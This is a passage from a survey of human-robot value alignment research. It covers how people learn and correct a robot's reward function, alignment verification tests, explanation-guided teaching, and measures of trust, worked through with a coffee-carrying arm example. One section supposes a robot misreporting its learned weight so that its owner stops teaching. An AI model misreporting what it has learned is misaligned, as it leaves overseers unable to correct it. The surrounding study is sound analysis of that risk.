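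Lost reward also measures a person's mistakes by the robot's own reward function, which can hide the mistakes that matter most to them. In the earlier example where the arm learned c = 0.2 and the printer lengthens the clear route to 1.3 m, the arm goes straight, for a reward of −1.2. An owner who expects the detour draws a route worth −1.3 under the arm's reward function. If the worst route is again 2 m long and passes the laptop, the owner scores 0.90, despite failing to foresee the arm carrying coffee past their laptop, which is the event they would most want to know about. The score is high because the arm's reward function undervalues the laptop.

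Measures of how well robots learn from people can also be unreliable. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) found that two measures used to evaluate reward learning can be arbitrarily bad indicators of how the robot will perform.

People should also be tested in conditions like those of the job. Sanneman and Shah count simultaneous tasks as one source of complexity, so a co-worker who will be typing beside the robot arm should probably be tested while typing.

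### Knowing the reasons and predicting the behaviour

Understanding a reward seems to involve more than one ability, so the quickest test may not measure everything a designer needs to know. Sanneman's thesis proposes four metrics of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's when the person's can't be read directly. After an experiment with human subjects, Sanneman used factor analysis to look for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The analysis found two groups, feature alignment and policy alignment, which correspond to feature and policy understanding. Feature ranking belongs to the first group and best demonstration to the second.

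Four metrics are few for a factor analysis, and tests with a similar format tend to group together regardless of what they measure. But other experiments support the same conclusion. In Sanneman and colleagues' colour task and Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, explanations improved people's understanding of the objective without clearly improving their plans or predictions. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used altered images of a game to explain the agents playing it. The images helped people identify each agent's strategy, but according to the study, choosing the right agent for a given problem also requires working out, for instance, that an aggressive agent can earn more from the very high rewards for eating blue ghosts.

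There is a good case for caring only about whether people can predict what the robot will do. A co-worker who wants to keep clear of the cup doesn't need to know whether it swings left because of a laptop or a phone. Many reward functions also produce identical behaviour, which limits what anyone can know about the robot's "real" reasons beyond what it does.

People can make correct predictions for the wrong reason. Suppose the arm avoids the laptop, which has always stood on the left of the desk, but the owner believes that the arm avoids the left side. The owner's predictions will be right until someone moves the laptop. But if the detours seem too long, the owner will teach the arm the wrong thing by trying to make it avoid the left side less. Asking the owner which features affect the arm's path would reveal the mistake.

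A single prediction about a desk with the laptop on the right would also reveal a false belief about the robot's reasons. In principle, then, the two tests can agree, because with enough varied desks a false belief about the reasons will lead to a false prediction somewhere. But nobody will sit through hundreds of desks, and a ranking takes a few seconds. For a co-worker, a handful of predictions about their own desk is probably enough. A teacher should get both tests, because teaching depends on knowing both the weights and the routes they produce.

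### The shortest test that proves agreement

*Value Alignment Verification* asks how few questions could settle the matter. It treats the reverse case, in which a person examines a robot, and likens the result to a driving test. A robot is aligned to within ε if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε,

where V*(s) is the most reward anyone could collect from s onwards and V_robot(s) is what the robot's policy collects, both by the person's reward function. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The aim is to find the smallest set of questions that passes aligned robots and fails the others, within chosen error rates.

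Suppose the owner's c is 0.5 and the office has five desks, where detours add 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m. The owner wants the arm to accept the first three detours and refuse the other two. Each correct answer limits the robot's own penalty c′, which must be above 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and below 0.6 and 0.8. The limits at 0.4 and 0.6 imply the other three, so a robot that accepts 0.4 m and refuses 0.6 m must get all five desks right. Two questions are therefore enough for any robot.

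In general, each answer gives an inequality on the robot's weights w′,

w′ · (μ_better − μ_worse) > 0,

where μ is again the list of feature totals for a trajectory. A standard technique, linear programming, then removes the redundant ones. Lee and colleagues' teaching constraints had the same form but used ≥, and the difference matters. A robot whose weights are all zero satisfies every ≥ constraint, because it is indifferent between all routes, and it could do anything at all.

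If a robot always maximises a reward that is linear in features the tester shares, passing the test shows that it is exactly aligned in that environment. The tester must be able to read the robot's weights, rewards or values, or have it compare trajectories. In a small island world, where the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for entering the water, two such comparisons are enough. Watching the robot act can never prove exact alignment, because it might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

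The paper also proves that two test environments can verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. But the tester must be able to construct any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

Accurate tests are harder to build from real people's preferences than from synthetic ones. In a driving simulation, the best tests built from synthetic preferences classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them had only six questions, distilled from 100 preferences. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

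The paper suggests that a robot might use the same method to test a person. The coffee arm could ask its owner about the 0.4 m and 0.6 m desks and conclude from two right answers that the owner can predict all five. However, someone who guesses would pass this test a quarter of the time. Asking each question three times and requiring every answer to be right cuts that to under 2%, but a person who understands the arm and slips on one answer in ten would then fail almost half the time. Allowing one mistake in six passes 89% of such people and 11% of guessers. Those error rates are tolerable for an office but not for an operating theatre.

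### Measuring partial agreement

A pass or fail doesn't show how far apart two reward functions are. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a graded measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones, and the coefficient compares the two orders pair by pair:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

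P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example is a car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks higher than staying parked under this reward function. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

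Rescaling the reward doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations. The coefficient therefore avoids the problem with comparing weights directly.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty. In each round, participants chose between two reward functions, trying to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Every participant completed all three conditions.

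| What participants saw | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvements over the reward functions alone were significant for both accuracy and workload. Without the coefficient, 55% of these fairly expert participants did no better than chance, which suggests that an owner given only the formula may struggle to understand it. Participants also made their choices in about half the time with the coefficient, but that difference was not significant and excludes the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

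It is less clear that anyone understood the reward functions better, because participants could simply pick whichever had the higher number. Ninety-one per cent said that the coefficient improved their understanding, but this was their own judgement, and the study did not test understanding separately. The expert was also simulated. Its ranking was computed from the task's measure of success, so it had none of the inconsistencies of a real person's ranking. The choice of 12 trajectories has better support, because in this grid, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

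The coefficient can compare any two rankings, so it could also test an owner's understanding. On the desk with the 1.4 m detour, an owner might correctly rank the 2 m ramble last but wrongly rank the straight route above the detour. One of the three pairs is then wrong, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33, whereas best demonstration gave 0.91. The coefficient has the opposite weakness to best demonstration, because swapping two nearly equal routes lowers it as much as swapping a good route and a terrible one.

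### Repairing a misunderstanding

A failed test is more useful if it also shows what to explain next. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) presents RARE, a system that works out what to explain from a person's actions, without a formal test. RARE assumes that people act sensibly on the reward they have in mind, so it infers from a bad move that the person doesn't know about part of the reward.

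1. The robot lists every combination of reward components that the person might know about, and works out how someone who knew only those would act.
2. It compares the person's actions with each version to find the likeliest.
3. It simulates where that version leads, then repeats the simulation with each missing component added.
4. It picks the component that would help most and, if this is worth an interruption, tells the person which move will fail and why.

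Suppose a new colleague guides the coffee arm by hand and takes the cup straight past the laptop, although a detour would add only 0.1 m. Under the choice model for the noisy learner, someone who knew about the penalty of 0.5 would do this about 2% of the time, compared with about 73% for someone who thought only distance counted. One pass therefore multiplies the odds that the colleague doesn't know about the laptop penalty by about 40, and the arm can mention it.

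Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people, who each played a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm. No colour could appear twice in a row or next to itself. When someone picked up a block that would make the puzzle impossible, the robot interrupted before they could place it. It warned some participants only that the move would lead to failure, and told others which rule they would end up breaking as well. Eight of the ten people who got only the warning lost the game, compared with two of the ten who also got the reason.

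The researchers had not predicted this difference, and the groups were small, but a gap this wide would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Participants' comments suggest that it arose because the losing moves looked legal and several people who got no reason did not believe the robot. One of the two who lost despite hearing the reason had been too absorbed in the game to take it in.

It is unclear whether RARE corrected anyone's understanding of the reward, because the researchers had used practice puzzles to check that participants understood both rules before the game began. Participants' mistakes may well have come from failing to see several moves ahead, which is a gap in policy understanding, and the reason may have helped by making the warning credible. If so, naming a component of the reward can help even when the person already knows about it.

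Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that RARE has limits. It looks only for missing components, so it would not detect that someone believes in a penalty that doesn't exist, such as one for pot plants. The number of combinations doubles with each component, reaching 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. RARE also requires the robot to know the true reward. That is reasonable in Sudoku, where the rules are fixed. But a colleague who takes coffee past the laptop may know about the penalty and think that half a metre is too much. The arm should then ask a question instead of correcting them.

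## Letting people find and correct errors in the robot's reward model

When the robot has learned the wrong reward, the person has to correct it, rather than being corrected as in RARE. An explanation might help them direct their teaching at the robot's errors. But people can understand a robot well and still teach it badly, so success should be judged by whether the robot's reward model improves.

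### Naming what the teaching left out

Demonstrations alone can't show whether an owner doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, so Merker and colleagues have the robot work out which feature is in doubt and ask the owner about it.

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to hold a feature steady when they attend to it.
2. It compares this with how much variation to expect. The researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features. This gave them two reference distributions for each feature, one of its variance when people attend to it and one of its variance when they don't.
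3. It finds the set of neglected features, H, that best explains the observed variances σᵢ²:

   P(H | σ²) ∝ P(H) · Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | feature i neglected or not, according to H).

A language model helps set P(H) by judging which features a typical person would care about, so the robot doesn't ask about every fork on the table.
4. It names the neglected features in a fixed sentence and asks for demonstrations that take them into account.
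5. It relearns the reward from all the demonstrations, treating the new ones as reliable evidence only about the neglected features and the old ones as reliable evidence about everything else.

Suppose the owner's five demonstrations pass 10, 20, 25, 35 and 40 cm from the laptop, with a standard deviation of about 12 cm. If attentive people typically vary by 5 cm and inattentive people by 15 cm, a spread this wide is about 300 times more likely from an inattentive person. A standard deviation of 8 cm would be about equally likely from either.

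Once the arm has asked about the laptop, an owner who cares about it will keep the cup away from it, and one who doesn't will probably continue to move the cup past it at any distance. The method can miss a feature that the layout holds constant. If the laptop stood in the same far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup would hardly vary, and the arm could mistake that lack of variation for careful attention by the owner.

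Merker and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, who guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each person tried three versions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the route it would currently take, or named the neglected feature. The researchers then relearned the reward and scored it by the true reward of the routes it rated highest, on a scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best.

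| What the robot did first | Change in score | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The reward model improved only when the robot named the feature, and the difference from each of the other versions was significant (p < 0.001). The improvement was small, about 2% of the scale, and the differences in workload and preference were not significant. Several people who preferred to see the route said it gave them something concrete to fix.

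The improvement also depended on step 5. When the researchers relearned the reward from the same explained demonstrations but treated all the data alike, the score fell by 0.017, much as it did in the other conditions. When they applied the reweighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. So the new demonstrations may not have been much better in themselves. Because the robot had asked about the laptop, it could reasonably assume that the person was attending to it, and this assumption accounted for much of the improvement. The robot could have made the same assumption without saying anything, though with less justification. Twelve people are too few to tell how much the sentence itself added.

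The sentence did change people's behaviour. Those given it mostly reported emphasising the feature it named, and they controlled the other features less closely. People who had watched the robot's route often misidentified the problem. But people given the sentence disagreed about what to demonstrate. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than people in the other conditions, while others kept as far away as they could. Distances from the laptop varied more than twice as much between people as they did with no guidance, but the average hardly changed.

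Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. For the coffee arm, naming the trade-off instead of the feature might be enough. The question "How far out of my way should I go to avoid the laptop?" is harder to misread than the statement "I am unsure about the laptop."

### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

Someone who struggled to control the distance to the laptop the first time may struggle again, so in the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot uses its diagnosis to choose preference queries instead.

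Before asking any questions, the robot edits what it learned from the demonstrations. It keeps its estimates for features the person taught well, moves the weights of irrelevant features towards zero, and discards its estimates for underspecified features. The paper calls the result an informed prior.

Discarding an estimate helps because a confident mistake takes many answers to undo. Suppose that, after careless demonstrations, the arm's belief about c is a bell curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the owner's true value is 0.5. Under that belief, 0.5 is about 3,000 times less plausible than 0.1. If β = 5, each answer choosing the 1.3 m detour over the straight route raises the plausibility of 0.5 relative to 0.1 by a factor of 2.7, so it takes eight such answers in a row to make the two values equally plausible. If the arm had discarded its estimate, 0.5 would be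 the more plausible of the two after one answer.

The robot then asks the question whose answer should give the most information about the weights. If c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, a choice between the straight route and the 1.3 m detour gives about 0.16 bits. A choice between two routes that both avoid the laptop gives none, because the answer doesn't depend on c. With the informed prior, nearly all the uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the robot mostly asks about them.

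In the paper's experiment, 12 people each answered ten queries on each of two tasks in four conditions. The conditions varied in whether the robot used the ordinary prior or the informed one, and in whether it named the underspecified feature and asked people to focus on it.

| Condition | Improvement over neither, in standard deviations | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 24.7 |
| Informed prior | 1.36 | 25.1 |
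| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 |

The prior and the explanation each improved the reward model significantly, and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The figures in the table are the average improvement divided by how much it varied between people, so 5.84 partly reflects how consistent the improvement was. The explanation also reduced workload and made the queries easier to answer. However, it did not make people feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not rank the explained versions significantly higher.

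The second study gives stronger evidence than the first that explanations improve the reward model, although it had only a dozen participants. In both studies, the researchers told participants what to want, including that the mug should stay away from the laptop, and measured how well the robot learned those preferences. Nobody was free to be indifferent to the laptop, so neither study tested whether the method can tell indifference from inattention, which was the original problem.

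Simulations in the same paper show that focusing people on one feature can eventually do harm. When the initial teaching had missed a single feature, naming it helped for the first few queries, but the reward model then got worse as the simulated person kept answering about that feature alone. In all four settings, with the ordinary prior, even a correct explanation left the robot worse off than no explanation.

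The coffee arm shows why. An owner who considers only the laptop will prefer the detour whether it adds 30 cm or 3 m. Every such answer fits a large c at least as well as a small one, so c keeps growing. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so the others shrink as c grows. The arm learns that the laptop matters, but not how much compared with anything else. One participant similarly reported being unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

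The simulated person ignored the other features completely, which real people may not do. In the user study, people were still better off with explanations after ten queries. The paper suggests directing attention to more features as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but does not settle when or how. The arm might naturally ask first whether the laptop matters, then how long a detour is worth taking.

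### Accepting and rejecting plans

A larger experiment tested whether people teach better when the robot keeps reporting what it has learned. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, had people direct three simulated robot scouts across a dangerous map. Only the person knew how much each of four goals mattered: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. In each round, every scout proposed a plan, and the person accepted or rejected it.

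The scouts began with equal weights and learned from the answers in two ways. They assumed that people usually accept plans that serve the important goals, and that people choose their answers to teach. Accepting or rejecting three plans gives eight possible combinations of answers, so the scouts looked for the weights that would make the actual combination a more helpful lesson than the other seven.

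The analysis included 135 participants in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals, another also read a sentence about each plan's main benefit, and the third got a full explanation that added each plan's costs and the scouts' current weights. All groups had the same learning algorithm, so any difference in what the scouts learned had to come from people's answers.

| Group | Rank correlation between the scouts' weights and the true ones | Average playing time |
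|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 20.8 min |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | 22.5 min |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 32.3 min |

With no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would give 50%. The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game (p < 0.001).

People given full explanations estimated the scouts' weights more accurately than those given brief explanations or only proposals, and those who saw only proposals did not improve during the game. But the scouts did not learn significantly better from people given full explanations than from people given brief ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had no attention to spare for the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting plans is too coarse a form of feedback for the detail to matter. If they are right about the feedback, full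 explanations would be more useful to an owner who can reply "half a metre" than to one who can only say yes or no.

This is some of the best evidence that explanations improve alignment, because the groups were fairly large and all used the same algorithm. However, the researchers assigned the weights, as in the coffee experiments, and the final analysis excluded 13 people as statistical outliers, seven of them from the group with full explanations.

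### Showing progress during teaching

People can also learn about a robot from the questions it asks. If the coffee arm offers its owner two routes that both keep well clear of the laptop, the owner can tell that it has learned something about the laptop, but the arm learns little from the answer. It would learn more by offering a choice between the straight route and a detour, but the owner might then think it still has no idea what to do.

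Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, tested this conflict in simulations and with people. Robots that chose questions only to gain information revealed no more about their learning than random questions did, while those that chose questions only to reveal their learning gained no more information than random questions would have given them. A method that combined both goals learned efficiently and kept people informed. Designers can set the balance between the goals, and the researchers prove that the method shifts towards revealing questions over repeated interactions. This seems sensible, because by then the robot has less to learn and more learning to reveal.

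Yuan and colleagues' robot scouts always proposed the plan that looked best under their current weights, partly because a plan chosen to gain information can make them look unreliable.

A robot can also show what it has learned without asking questions. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), the robot predicts what the teacher is about to demonstrate, so a wrong prediction reveals a gap in what it has learned. In an online study, 87 people taught a simulated learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. When feedback was on, the learner moved towards the bin it expected the person to choose before the demonstration continued.

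The effect of feedback depended on what was wrong with the learner. Feedback improved learning when the learner started out biased towards the nearest bin, because people responded with more examples from the outer ring. It made no difference to a learner with no bias. Feedback worsened the final performance of a learner that lacked a feature it needed, because people kept demonstrating a rule that the learner could not represent, but it also stopped them from overestimating what the learner knew. Everyone taught without feedback first and with it second, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

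The researchers then tried this with a real PR2 robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected, without telling people what the movement meant. Only nine of the 17 participants worked it out, and the feedback improved learning only for them. Some of the other eight thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or nodding. Hardly anyone noticed that the speed of the head movement indicated confidence. A sentence of instruction at the start would probably have helped more than a better head movement.

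### Correcting the explanation

An owner could also directly correct the reasons behind the arm's behavior. Suppose the laptop was on the left side of the desk in every demonstration. The arm might have learned to avoid either the laptop or the left side, and more demonstrations with the laptop in the same place would be consistent with both.

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes a method called REVEALE for such cases. A tester picks a familiar situation and asks the robot to explain its reward there. The coffee arm might give a reward of −0.5 for passing the laptop and attribute all of it to being on the left. The owner rejects this explanation because the reward is correct but the reason for it is wrong. The arm then draws another reward function that fits the demonstrations and explains that one, and the owner picks the explanation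 closer to the truth. The arm updates its reward to match, and they repeat this until the arm passes every test.

A tester can find an error without foreseeing the situation in which the robot would fail. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has seen drivers stop for people walking dogs but has never encountered a dog alone. If the car explains that dogs contribute almost nothing to its decision to stop, a tester can see that it might not stop for a stray.

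Feedback on explanations can be very efficient in theory. If the reward is linear and the explanation is its gradient, the explanation is simply the list of weights. One complete explanation written by the tester would therefore determine the reward, although a tester who could write it could also have programmed the robot. Ranking two random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so removing x% of them takes

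k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

rankings, or about seven for 99%. Real explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 rankings for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

In those experiments, extra demonstrations eventually stopped helping because they contained nothing about new situations. Feedback on explanations did help. In a grid world where the training data contained no lava, it reduced the average cost of the agent's routes from 7.72 to 2.50, as low as with the true reward. But the experiments simulated the tester's judgements, so they don't show whether people can rank dozens of explanations accurately, or would want to.

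Rankings can't help if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which lets people change the robot's features in ordinary language. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model can add a feature for distance to the laptop, widen it to cover all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature for distance to a bowl. In simulated tasks that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is optimal, while a method that could only add features scored 0.69.

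Twelve people also typed corrections to simulated robots and rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance and for understanding what they meant. They saw the robot's current route beside the ideal one, which makes errors easier to spot than they would be at a real desk. FLEX does not use what people say about weights, so telling the robot to stay even further from the laptop would not change c. To change c, the owner would have to give demonstrations or answer preference queries.

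### Wrong objectives from a wrong picture of the robot

These methods assume that people can recognise a wrong objective when they see it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that this overlooks a basic cause of misalignment. People choose an objective by imagining what the robot will do with it. If they are wrong about what it will do, they will choose the wrong objective, however clearly they can state it.

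In one example, someone asks a household robot for tea. The quickest way to make it is with poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, which the person hadn't considered. The person also gives the robot a plan that involves climbing a ladder to fetch the good leaves, but the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still use the plan to work out what the person thinks would be true at the end: the tea is ready, the leaves are good, and the robot has moved and climbed a ladder. The real goal must include making tea and can't include anything outside that list. Each of the other three facts may or may not be part of the goal, which leaves eight possible goals, and the robot can ask about those facts directly.

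Asking a person whether tea is all they want would not work, because people don't mention things they can't imagine being otherwise, such as tea containing water.

The same can happen with a reward weight. Suppose the owner sets c to 0.2 because every clear route they can picture adds less than 20 cm. On the desk they have in mind, the arm always avoids the laptop, as they want. If the arm reports that it will go up to 20 cm out of its way, they will agree that this is correct, and the error will remain even though the explanation is accurate. They would object only if the arm also showed them a desk with the printer on it, where it goes straight past the laptop. An explanation meant to catch errors should therefore include consequences the person may not expect.

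Mechergui and Sreedharan study simple planning problems with definite goals, and they tested their algorithm's computational performance but not how people respond to it. The algorithm also depends on working out what the person believes about the robot, which is harder for a stranger's view of a robot arm than for a written plan. But their argument doesn't depend on the algorithm's details, and it applies to anyone who sets a reward weight without seeing its effect.

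### When the explanation is wrong or leading

The user study of preference queries, like the earlier one with the Franka arm, supplied the robot with the correct diagnosis. In simulation, robots that made their own diagnosis sometimes got it wrong. When they classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, they discarded what they had learned about it and performed worse at first, until new answers made up for the loss. Explaining a wrong diagnosis to a person could make this worse. If the coffee arm wrongly said that it was uncertain about keeping the cup upright, the owner would concentrate on the cup and leave the arm's mistake about the laptop uncorrected.

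An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Mahmud and colleagues tried REVEALE with saliency maps, which show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction. A tester may therefore approve a map showing that dogs strongly affect the reward, even if the car is rewarded for hitting them. In the task with dogs and pedestrians, the average cost was 4.19 with no explanations and 15.6 with feedback on saliency maps, compared with 2.00 for the true reward.

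The harm from misreporting a weight depends on how the owner replies. Suppose the owner wants c to be 0.5 m and the arm has learned 0.2 m. If the arm reports 0.5 m, the owner stops teaching, which is worse than if it had reported nothing. If it reports 0.1 m and the owner tells it to increase the limit by 40 cm, it ends up at 0.6 m. But if the owner replies that the limit should be 0.5 m, the arm ends up there whatever it reported. Asking people for the value they want is therefore safer than asking for a change to the current one.

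Even an accurate explanation can influence a person's answer. An owner who has never minded coffee near the laptop may start keeping it away simply because the arm's question suggests that they should. The arm would then learn a preference that its own question created. None of these experiments measured how often this happens, because they all told people what to want.

Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could ask whether the feature matters before asking for demonstrations. This would help if the owner finds it easy to say no. The arm could also include a few queries that don't mention the laptop. If the owner accepts 50 cm detours when the arm names the laptop but only 10 cm detours when it doesn't, either the owner had overlooked the laptop until the arm named it or the question is influencing their answer. The arm should then show both routes again and ask which they would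 want on an ordinary day.

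## Measuring the effect on trust and reliance

An explanation can change how people treat a robot even if the robot's reward model stays the same. Suppose the coffee arm proposes one of two routes before each trip, and its owner accepts the proposal or chooses the other route. By the owner's standard, 80 of the first 100 proposals are right. The owner then reads an explanation of how the arm chooses, and 80 of the next 100 proposals are also right.

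| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong proposals accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 17 |
| All proposals accepted | 80 | 93 |
| Correct outcomes | 80 | 79 |

An outcome is correct if the owner accepts a right proposal or rejects a wrong one, so there were 70 + 10 = 80 correct outcomes before the explanation and 76 + 3 = 79 after it. The owner made one more mistake after the explanation, and would have done slightly better by accepting every proposal unread. Researchers who counted only acceptances would conclude that the explanation had worked, because acceptance rose by 13 points.

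The mistakes also became more serious. If rejecting a good route wastes one minute and accepting a bad one leads to an average of ten minutes of mopping, the total time lost rises from 110 minutes to 174.

Acceptance mixes two things that psychologists keep apart. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and bias is how ready they are to accept advice of either kind. A common measure of sensitivity is

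d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right proposals the person accepts, F is the share of wrong ones they accept, and z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Here H rises from 0.875 to 0.95 and F from 0.5 to 0.85, so d′ falls from 1.15 to 0.61. The explanation made the owner readier to agree and worse at noticing when to refuse.

A better explanation could have improved the outcomes without changing the acceptance rate. Suppose the owner wants c to be 0.5, the arm has learned 0.2, and all 20 wrong proposals are for desks where the clear route adds between 20 and 50 cm. An owner who understood this would accept the 80 right proposals and reject the other 20. The acceptance rate would be 80%, as it was at the start, and all 100 outcomes would be correct.

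### Questionnaires, choices and checks

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) sort measures of trust in robots into questionnaires, observable choices and bodily signals such as heart rate and eye movements. Bodily signals are hard to interpret because their relationship to trust is complex. Questionnaires are the most common measure, partly because researchers can easily repeat them during an experiment.

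Two trust questionnaires may measure quite different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) used one in which people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and another with statements such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy." A coffee arm that moved smoothly past the laptop every time might score well on the second and badly on the first.

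Choices are closer to reliance, but a person can agree with a robot without relying on it. An owner who would have picked the same route anyway hasn't relied on the arm's proposal. To check for this, researchers can ask for the person's choice first and then see whether the robot changes it. In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, people imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. The robot then argued for a different one, and the researchers counted how often people switched. This measures the robot's influence, but not whether people were wise to switch.

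People can also rely on a robot by not checking it. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, recorded how often people verified automated advice, and how accurate and quick their decisions were. Fewer checks can mean well-founded trust or carelessness, so it matters which proposals people check. If checking a proposal takes one minute and catching a bad one saves ten, the owner should check whenever the chance of a bad proposal is above 10%. An owner who knows about the 20 cm limit would check when there is a printer on the desk and otherwise carry on typing.

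### Knowing the values, sharing them and seeing success

The owner's trust may rise after an explanation because they now know how the arm weighs distance against the laptop, because they have learned that it makes the same trade-off they would, or because it did well on the trips they watched.

Learning that the penalty c is 0.2 should make an owner who wants 0.5 trust the arm less around a printer, and make a colleague who wants 0.2 trust it more. A study with equal numbers of both kinds of people might find no change in average trust, even though everyone had become better informed. Twenty successful trips across a tidy desk would raise both people's trust, even though the arm would have completed them whether its penalty was 0.2 or 0.5.

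Researchers could separate the causes by varying whether people see c and whether it matches their own, while keeping the arm's record the same. This is difficult because people with different values judge the same record differently. If the arm goes straight past the laptop, saving 30 cm and spilling nothing, the colleague would consider the trip a success, but the owner would consider it a near miss.

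The cause of a bad result can also be unclear. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, distinguish harm caused by a mistaken assessment, such as failing to detect a threat, from harm caused by a choice, such as taking the faster route over the safer one. The coffee arm might spill coffee on the laptop because its camera missed the laptop, or because the arm detected the laptop but judged the detour too long. The owner needs a better camera in the first case and a larger c in the second, but could not tell which from a single trust score taken after the spill.

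### A simulation of shared values

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studies shared values in a simulated military search. A soldier goes through a series of buildings that may contain a threat. At each one, a drone estimates the danger, and a robot recommends going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The armoured robot prevents injury but takes time to arrive.

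The person and the recommending robot each have their own reward function,

R = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost),

where w is the weight on health. Meeting a threat without armour costs 10 units of health, and using the armour costs 10 units of time. The soldier makes the final decision.

Trust is a number t between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, so its average is α / (α + β). Once the soldier knows what was in the building, the model compares the recommended action with the alternative, using the soldier's weights. If the recommendation turned out at least as well, α grows by a fixed amount, and otherwise β does. These amounts differ from person to person, and Bhat and colleagues took them from an earlier experiment. The soldier follows a recommendation with probability

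t + (1 − t)p,

where p is the chance that they would have chosen the same action unaided.

Bhat and colleagues found that trust could fall very low when a cautious person was paired with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. Trust fell further when 70% of buildings contained a threat than when 30% did. When the risk was low, people kept trusting even a misaligned robot.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the soldier's w is 0.7, the robot's is 0.3, and the drone is always right. The robot's penalty is 3 for a threat and 7 for using the armour, so it always recommends going straight in. The soldier's penalties are the reverse, so this is bad advice in every building with a threat. In an empty building it is good advice, because going straight in carries no penalty. If successes and failures count equally, average trust drifts towards 0.7 in the safer town and 0.3 in the more dangerous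 one, because the disagreement only shows in buildings with a threat.

An aligned pair can also end up with low trust if both are extremely cautious. Suppose w is 0.95 for each. The penalty is then only 0.5 for wearing the armour and 9.5 for meeting a threat without it, so both would want the armour whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5%. The robot therefore recommends it almost everywhere. But whenever a building is empty, the soldier would have been 0.5 better off without the armour, so the recommendation counts as a failure in the model. With threats in 30% of buildings, about 70% of the recommendations fail, although the soldier would have made nearly all of them too.

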